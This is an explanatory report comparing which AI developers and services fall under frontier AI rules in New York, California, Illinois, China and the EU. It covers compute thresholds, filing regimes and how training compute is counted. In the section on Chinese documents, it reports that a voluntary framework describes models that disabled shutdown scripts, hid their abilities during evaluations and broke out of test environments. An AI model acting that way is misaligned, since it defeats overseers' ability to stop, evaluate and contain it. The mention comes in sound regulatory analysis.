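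The final text also dropped a clause about selling models, a change that drew less notice. Under the first version, a developer that sold all its rights in a frontier model passed its responsibilities to the buyer, who then counted as the large developer. The final text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. If a failing start-up sold its model outright to a bank, the bank would not obviously be a frontier developer, since it did not train the model. It might become one by training the model further or by buying the start-up.

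The first version of New York's act did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they engaged in academic research. The final text excludes such research from the act altogether, but only at institutions in New York State, and also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership. A university in Massachusetts whose frontier model operates in New York therefore gets no exemption, though it would have had one under the first version. Cooley finds no comparable exemption in California, where a private university with enough revenue could in principle be a large frontier developer. These differences are mostly theoretical while a single training run at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

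New York also kept its territorial limit, so the act covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but as Cooley notes, California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. A Texas laboratory that blocked customers in both states and did no development in New York would be outside the New York act as worded. Its position in California would depend on how a court applied the presumption. Few developers are likely to test this. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that state laws of this type cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they extend to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

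These exemptions and the territorial clause are the main differences in scope between the two states. Under New York's enforcement clause, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its release report breaks the law without risking a fine under that clause. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement applies to anyone who develops or deploys a "large frontier model" in the state, a term the act doesn't define. It presumably means a large frontier developer's frontier model, since only those companies have to file the statement.

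### One laboratory under three tests

A hypothetical independent laboratory illustrates the effect of New York's change. It has trained a foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it to customers in both states. It had $300 million of revenue last year and has spent $400 million on compute.

Under SB 53, the laboratory is a frontier developer because its model used twice the threshold amount of compute. It is not a large frontier developer, because its revenue is $200 million below the threshold for that category. Its $400 million of compute spending does not affect either classification. The laboratory must publish the basic release report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect safety staff who raise concerns. It need not have a safety framework or publish any assessment of catastrophic risk.

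The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered the laboratory because of its spending, regardless of its revenue. Not all of the $400 million would have counted, since some of it probably went on experiments and on running the model for customers. But the final training run alone would almost certainly have passed $100 million, because 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $167 million even at the lower of the two illustrative prices above. As a large developer, the laboratory would have had every duty in the act, including writing and publishing a safety protocol, keeping detailed records of its tests, putting safeguards in place, and holding back the model if its release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

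Under the amended act, the laboratory is again a frontier developer but not a large one. Its duties are close to those in California, except that it must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days and its staff get no special protection. The amendment moved the company from the strictest treatment in the three texts to one of the lightest, although its model did not change.

Other companies gained duties under the amendment. A software company with $2 billion of revenue might spend $92 million on compute to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It would have had no duties under the first version but has all of them under the amended one. The laboratory in the earlier example would also have every duty under the amended act if a large technology company controlled it, because the parent's revenue would count.

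### Illinois

Illinois has since adopted the same trigger. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Its definition of a frontier developer omits the words about the compute a developer "intends to use" but still covers anyone who initiates the training of a frontier model. The engrossed bill, the version passed by its first chamber, contains no exemption for universities.

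The main addition in Illinois's law is a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer's compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that first passes the revenue threshold after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

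## What brings an AI service under testing rules in China?

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services impose basic duties on anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms (Article 17). Neither trigger depends on company size, so a start-up with four employees can have the same duties as Alibaba.

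### Services offered to the public

The basic duties concern the running of the service, and none of them requires a test before launch. A provider is responsible for the output as if it had published the content itself. It must use lawfully sourced training data, stop any illegal output it discovers, handle complaints, and explain its data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

Internal use is exempt, so a steelmaker whose engineers use a language model to summarise maintenance reports has no duties under the Measures. But the Measures don't define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover a service open only to, for example, the 40,000 members of a professional association.

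A foreign company can be covered without having an office in China. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, act against a service from abroad that breaks the rules. The CAC can ask other bodies to take "technical measures" (in the translation that AGORA reproduces), which in practice means blocking the service.

### The public-opinion test

The test predates generative AI. It comes from provisions on security assessment that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in November 2018. The provisions cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to take a particular action. The regulators were worried about posts that spread quickly among large numbers of users. They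 later used the same test in rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022 and created the algorithm filing, and in rules on AI-generated and AI-altered media, which took effect in January 2023.

A chatbot does not resemble a forum, because someone who asks it for a recipe isn't addressing other people. It can meet this test only under the general clause, on the ground that its answers could influence what many people believe or do.

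The regulator appears to read the clause broadly. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026) lists three services that run on mobile phones among the latest filings. A model that runs on the user's own phone is about as far from a public forum as a generative service can be. A filing doesn't prove that a service meets the test, since a cautious company may file to avoid the risk of suspension. Still, it is safest to assume that any chatbot or image generator open to consumers meets it.

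### The narrower final text

The CAC's April 2023 draft had no such condition. Its Article 6 would have required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI product to the public. The draft referred to the 2018 provisions only for the assessment procedure.

The final Measures, issued three months later, limited the assessment to services that meet the public-opinion test. They also expressly exempted research and internal use, whose status the draft had left unclear. A tool that only removes backgrounds from photographs would have needed an assessment under the draft, but arguably doesn't under the final text.

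The change probably made little difference for general-purpose chatbots, because almost all of them seem to meet the test. The exemption for research and internal use matters more to AI laboratories, because it lets them train and study a model of any size without an assessment, as long as they don't offer it to the public.

### Filing and registration

Article 17 mentions only an algorithm filing, but in practice there are two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative products, under which the provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and makes a separate generative AI filing through the CAC's provincial office. A conventional recommendation system, such as one that ranks videos, needs only the algorithm filing.

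Applications that directly call a model that has already completed its filing can use a lighter procedure, called registration, which the CAC's local offices handle. For example, if a travel company builds a trip planner that sends customers' questions to another company's filed model, the travel company registers the planner, and the other company's filing covers the model. If the travel company trained its own model, it would have to file. In either case, it must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

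According to the CAC's notice, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the earlier filings.

The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). By the end of 2025 there were 748, along with 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers completed 446 filings and 330 registrations in 2025, then another 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations are growing faster, as one would expect if more companies are building on existing models instead of training their own.

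These figures count services, and one company can file several, so they don't show how many models China has. But this trigger is much wider than the European and American ones, since very few of the 1,245 services can involve a model near 10^25 operations.

Filing takes longer than a simple notification would. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This suggests that they review the substance of applications. Companies have complained about duplicated compliance work and too many steps before launch. Legal scholars at Zhejiang University responded with their own draft AI law, as Caixin (财新网) reported in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

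The CAC also pursues services that break the rules. By July 2026, the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is several times the number of filed and registered services. But the campaign also targeted illegal content, so the figure does not show how many products had skipped a filing.

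### What the assessment tests

Providers carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else to, and submit the results with their filing. They follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It was developed from a technical document that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in early 2024. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is formally voluntary, but a provider would struggle to complete its filing without following it.

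The 2024 document details the method. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks.

For the assessment, the provider draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Another uses at least 300 questions that the model should answer, including some on Chinese history and politics. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a model that avoids every sensitive subject fails.

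A model can pass the main test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That tolerance may be reasonable for offensive or inaccurate content, but it would be far too loose for questions about weapons, where a single useful answer could do great harm. The document told providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

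### Four cases

A chatbot open to consumers is the simplest case. Its developer offers generated content to the public, and the service almost certainly meets the public-opinion test, so the developer must complete the assessment and both filings, even if the model is very small by international standards.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a model sold only to businesses. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has no consumer app and offers its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Article 22 of the Measures defines providers to include those who offer generative AI services "through programmable interfaces", so using an API doesn't exempt the company. But the rules apply only if it serves the public, and the Measures don't specify whether business customers count as the public.

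If those customers are all factories that use the model internally, the company has a good argument that nobody is serving the public. If one customer runs a public chat app, that app must be filed or registered, and the customer can use registration, the lighter procedure, only if the underlying model has completed its filing. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to file, whatever its own legal position. The same requirement makes it difficult to build a public Chinese app on a foreign model that has no filing.

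Publishing a model's weights for download is probably not a regulated service. The Measures apply to those who use a model to provide generated content, and a developer that only uploads weights generates nothing for the people who download them. A developer that also runs a chat app, as DeepSeek does, is covered because of the app. Anyone else who uses the weights to serve the mainland public also becomes a provider. A company that downloads and retrains the weights would probably have to file separately, because it no longer directly calls the model that the original developer filed.

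The Measures do not cover a model kept inside a laboratory, however powerful it is. A laboratory could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it to write code for the next model without needing a security assessment under Article 17, even if the model were capable of serious cyberattacks. The duty would arise only when the laboratory offered the model to the public, and the assessment would then focus mainly on content.

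### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Chinese authorities have since issued several documents that bear on scope, but they differ greatly in legal force.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What brings someone within it |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding since January 2026 | Its AI article sets no trigger |
| AI Ethical Review Measures | Binding; issued March 2026 | AI activities that may pose ethical risks |
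| Interim Measures on human-like interaction services | Binding since July 2026 | Public services that offer ongoing emotional interaction |
| Rules for large handlers of personal information | Draft, August 2026 | Handling the data of more than 10 million people |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft, October 2026; registration duty already binding | Moving listed technology abroad |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary, September 2026 | Nothing; it is guidance |

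The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add its first article on AI. That article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not identify any models or developers that must be tested, so Article 17 of the Interim Measures remains the general trigger.

The ethics rules may reach further than Article 17. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review those activities. Some high-risk work that affects human behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review. The activities need not be public services, so the rules could apply to work inside a laboratory, though an ethics review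 does not test what a model can do.

### Rules with user numbers

The rules on human-like interaction services cover AI companions, virtual partners and other services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional contact. The rules exclude customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, educational services and scientific research. They supplement the 2023 Measures, so a companion app may need to comply with both.

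A provider must complete a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial CAC office before launching a service of any size. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a companion app launches in January with 500 users and passes 100,000 monthly active users in June, its provider needs one assessment before the launch and another in June. Significant technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment.

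Adding a companion feature to an existing service also requires an assessment, so an ordinary chatbot can come under these rules later. App stores must check that human-like services have completed their assessments and filings before listing them. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered people's lives or health and caused harm, so suspension of the service is likely to be a greater deterrent.

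The 2018 provisions already required a new assessment when a significant rise in users greatly increased a service's influence on opinion or its power to mobilise people, but they gave no figure. The new user thresholds are easier to apply, and they measure how many people a service could harm, but not how powerful its underlying model is. The assessment covers areas including training data, users in crisis, protection of children and elderly people, and how long people spend on the service.

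The draft rules on personal information would apply to any organisation that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, according to *中国发布《大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）》，聚焦AI时代个人信息保护新范式* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). An earlier draft covered only online platforms with 50 million registered or 10 million monthly users. The change could bring in a company that trains models on personal data but has few users. The rules would give such a company data protection duties, including compliance audits, but would not require it to test its models.

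### Compute and capability in Chinese documents

A draft revision of China's export catalogue contains a compute threshold like those in American laws. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The draft's criteria for large-model technology include training compute of 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft doesn't identify which assessments count, so a developer in the top ten in one but not another could not tell whether it was covered.

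The compute figure is the same as California's and New York's, but exceeding it would trigger export controls on the technology instead of duties to assess and disclose risks. A laboratory could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offer it across China with only the usual Article 17 assessment.

China's draft export controls would largely exempt access to a model from abroad. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, such as through open-source release, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences.

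The catalogue would also ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said these controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The draft addresses some of the same dangers as the American laws, but only when the technology leaves the country.

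Part of this scheme has applied since 16 October. The Commerce Ministry's notice requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies abroad, license them for use there or pass control of them to a foreign owner (商务部, 2026). Public consultation on the catalogue itself closed on 15 November.

The fullest official treatment of frontier risk, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is voluntary. It describes models that have disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities during evaluations, or broken out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It recommends grading risks by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. A binding rule based on these criteria would take into account both capability and reach,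 whereas Article 17 considers only the service.

In a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledged that the framework is not compulsory but said regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The recommended standard for filings shows how a formally voluntary document can become hard to avoid once officials expect companies to follow it. So far, though, no filing requirement appears to depend on the framework's warnings about loss of control.

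Officials are also leading work on a safety benchmark for AI models, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and false output (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a voluntary framework for frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It proposes "red lines" that developers should not cross.

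China still has no single national AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November 2026. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, announced that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. She also called on developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026). Binding standards for the development stage could apply to laboratory models that the Interim Measures exempt, but the reports of her announcement mention no threshold for deciding which models the standards would cover.

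## How is training compute counted, and what counts as one model?

Whether a model reaches the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York depends on which operations the developer counts. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give two formulas and a list of what to include, while California and New York each cover this in one sentence. The total also depends on what counts as one model, since further training of the same model adds to its count.

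### Two formulas

Providers may choose their own method of estimation, but the European Commission describes two in detail. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP (C) is the product of the number of chips (N), how long they run in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (H), and the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice (U). One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the chips achieved half of that, as the Commission assumes, the run took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

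The second formula works from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A token counts every time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

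The hardware and parameter formulas should roughly agree. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, applies both to a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The hardware formula gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP and the parameter formula gives 2.0 × 10^22.

The final guidelines offer the second formula only for "some dense" large language models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The draft defined P as the number of parameters active in each pass, which would have suited both designs. The final text defines P as the total number of parameters and leaves providers of mixture-of-experts models to count operations directly or use the hardware formula. Most of these providers will probably use the second formula anyway, with the number of active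 parameters as P.

A provider's estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in its own best judgement, and it must document its assumptions. The draft was stricter and accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The wider margin is realistic for an estimate made before training ends, but it means a company can honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, follow the estimation rules, and still have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

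### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The state laws include compute from "the original training run" and later modifications, but give no further detail.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on broad data | Counts | Counts |
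| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Counts for the developer's own models; unclear for other people's |
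| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100 towards the 10^25 threshold, because it needed all 100 to find the best 10. For the 10^23 threshold that marks a general-purpose model, the company counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, which excludes generating data.

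When a company distils a larger parent model by training a small model on its private outputs, it must count the compute used to produce those outputs but not the compute used to train the parent. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and distil it into a smaller model with a count of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The parent could still be a systemic-risk model, but the smaller model would not be presumed to be one.

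Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including the parent model's training. They expect developers to exploit a narrower count, and they consider distillation the most pressing case. They read the Commission's draft guidelines as counting parent models, but the final guidelines exclude them. One practical argument for excluding them is that a company that distils another company's closed model will rarely know how much compute went into it, but this doesn't explain why a developer should leave out a parent it trained itself.

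Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety work never pushes a model over a threshold. The EU exempts evaluations, but it counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests because that training updates the model's parameters. Refusal training usually uses little compute compared with pre-training, so developers seem very unlikely to skip it to lower their total by a fraction of a percent.

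None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses once it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how regulators might govern this stage, finds that existing compute thresholds attach no duties to it.

### What the state laws leave open

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same sentence as California's law to say how training compute is counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes California's count as cumulative, which is clearly right for a developer that keeps training its own model.

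The treatment of synthetic data is much less clear. Suppose a developer spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations on training and another 10^25 on generating private training data. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the data generation took place before the training run and didn't modify any model. On an ordinary reading it probably doesn't count, which leaves the model just below the threshold. A court or regulator could decide that generating the data was part of the run. Neither statute gives a formula or an error margin, so a developer this close to the threshold has to choose its own method and defend it later.

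The new office that administers New York's act could settle such questions by adopting rules to implement it. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would extend the same uncertainty to the whole country, because the July text from Representative Lori Trahan's office repeats California's counting sentence almost word for word.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold.

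The company also trained on synthetic text. It used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, kept the best 1 trillion and deleted the rest. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating all 10 trillion tokens added 2 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so EU law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

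In this case, the rule on discarded samples determines whether the total reaches the threshold. If the company had to count only the tokens it kept, generation would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

The company might also escape by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public text. That makes sense for data a company finds on the internet, but as worded the exemption also covers data the company publishes itself, which would bring the total back to 9 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with open resources in general, and suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before it started work on the model.

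Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. The model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it to favour those that score well. These attempts closely resemble private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them presumably counts, including for failed attempts. A provider that applied the 6 × P × D formula only to the tokens it trained on would miss some of that compute. The AI Office observed in an April 2025 draft that pre-training still made up the vast majority of training compute. The formula is less useful where that is no longer true.

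### DeepSeek-V3

The compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, depends heavily on the choice of P. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
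| Hardware formula, 2.8 million chip-hours at half of peak speed | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first estimate is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The second is wrong because it counts all the parameters, most of which are not used for a given token, and it would put the model far into the EU's stricter class. The third uses the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, with the peak speed and utilisation from the Commission's H100 example. DeepSeek's chips were H800s, an export version with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. DeepSeek did part of the training in a faster 8-bit format, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. Doubling the third estimate to allow for this still leaves it just under 10^25.

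Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on outputs from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, and that the widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1's training. The EU's distillation rule would also leave out R1's training. DeepSeek would have to count the compute used to generate any private outputs, but this is unlikely to change the result. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times V3's whole training set, to close the gap between the first estimate and the threshold.

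### The one-third rule

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the number of parameters stays the same, that is about a third of the original training tokens, so someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could add nearly 5 trillion more without becoming a provider under this test.

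The draft used fixed amounts of compute instead of a fraction. The Commission explains that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fraction treats the two more equally. It accepts that few modifications today use enough compute to meet the threshold.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute went into the original model. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

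The fallback can reverse the result. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on further training of someone else's model, which took 9 × 10^25. A third of the original is 3 × 10^25, so a company that knows this figure isn't a provider. A company that can neither find nor estimate the figure has exceeded the fallback line six times over. It becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, with all the duties that brings. (For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties would cover only the modification.)

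It seems odd that the same modification to the same model can bring the heaviest duties or none, depending on what the original developer discloses. The modifier has a strong reason to obtain the original model's training compute or produce a defensible estimate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, advises original providers to consider which terms on modifications to add to their licences. Their customers would benefit from asking for the training compute figure in return.

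The final guidelines also dropped a draft rule that would have presumed a modifier to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if it took a model from below 10^25 FLOP to above it and could be expected to know the original figure. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so under the final test the modifier is not a provider, and the original developer's model remains below the threshold. This gap affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Above one third, the modifier becomes a provider and must count the compute behind the weights it started from. The guidelines don't cover the case where several companies modify a model in turn, each adding a little less than a third.

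Compute is also a weak measure of what a modification does. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning significantly improves a language model's performance at 14.4% of the original compute, less than half the Commission's one-third threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind, separating minor fine-tuning and new system prompts (standing instructions to the model) from substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking. The Commission could cover some of the same cases, because one third is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. A modifier that uses 10^21 FLOP to remove a model's refusals has arguably changed its systemic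 risk, though this is not very clear from the guidelines.

Who modified a model is sometimes unclear. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer keeps the weights. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider made the modification.

### The same modification in California

In the earlier example, the original developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train the model and the modifier used another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's threshold is 10^26, so the modified model exceeds it only if the modifier must count the original developer's operations.

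California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer appear to count compute differently. The first includes computing for the original training run and for later modifications, which suggests adding the two together. The second, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the modifier has used only 2 × 10^25 operations. If both definitions mean what they appear to, the modified model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer, because the original company never trained a model above the threshold and the modifier never used enough compute.

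The text is probably best read as not covering a company that only modifies another developer's model. If modifiers had to count the original developer's compute, a bank with $2 billion of revenue that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model for an afternoon would become a large frontier developer and have to write and publish a safety framework. The legislature is unlikely to have meant that, but the text doesn't rule it out, and New York's wording is identical. The federal FRONTIER Act leaves out the phrase about what the person has used, so it is somewhat easier to read as covering modifiers.

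According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the vetoed SB 1047 expressly covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The modifier in this example would not have met that test either, because it used less compute and the original model was below 10^26 operations. SB 53 has no such threshold for fine-tuning.

If the original developer does the same further training itself, it has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations on one model and is clearly a frontier developer.

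### One pre-training run, one model

Under the EU guidelines, the European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and that everything the provider later builds on that run is the same model, whatever name it is sold under. In its answers to questions, the Commission says it chose this reading for legal certainty, because it is currently hard to define which changes are big enough to make a new model. The draft guidelines had set a threshold, treating a provider's own modification as a distinct model for the systemic-risk duties if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

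Compute therefore accumulates across versions. If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning over several updates, the model is above the threshold, even if no single update was large.

The grace period to August 2027, for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, favours providers because it covers a model throughout its life. The Commission acknowledges that it may therefore still apply to a release made now.

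Suppose a provider pre-trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and put it on the EU market in May 2025. In December 2026, after another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it releases a much stronger version under a new name. The new version still counts as the May 2025 model, so the provider has until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that releases a weaker model in December 2026 from a fresh pre-training run must comply at once. Another company that did the same reinforcement learning on the original weights must also comply at once, because it used more than a third of the original model's training compute and therefore counts as the provider of a new model.

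This result is hard to justify on grounds of risk, though the Commission's wish for certainty is understandable. It rewards providers for building on old pre-training runs at a time when later training has become a bigger source of new capabilities. Outsiders also can't tell which releases benefit. The Commission concedes that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process.

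The one-model reading can also conflict with the distillation rule. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base model, so V3 and R1 share a pre-training run and are one model on the Commission's reading. R1's reinforcement learning should then count toward that model's total. But R1 was also a parent in V3's distillation, and the guidelines exclude a parent's training compute even when the parent and the distilled model are the same model. The guidelines don't specify which rule prevails. This compute is probably too small to matter for DeepSeek, but it could matter for a provider that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and then distils the result back into its main model.

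New York's act has no comparable grace period, but it avoids part of the problem by attaching duties to releases. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. Large frontier developers must describe in their frameworks how they determine whether a modification is substantial, so the companies largely decide when this duty applies.

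### Self-reported figures

All these rules depend on numbers that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme, none of which has an independent technical way to check that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

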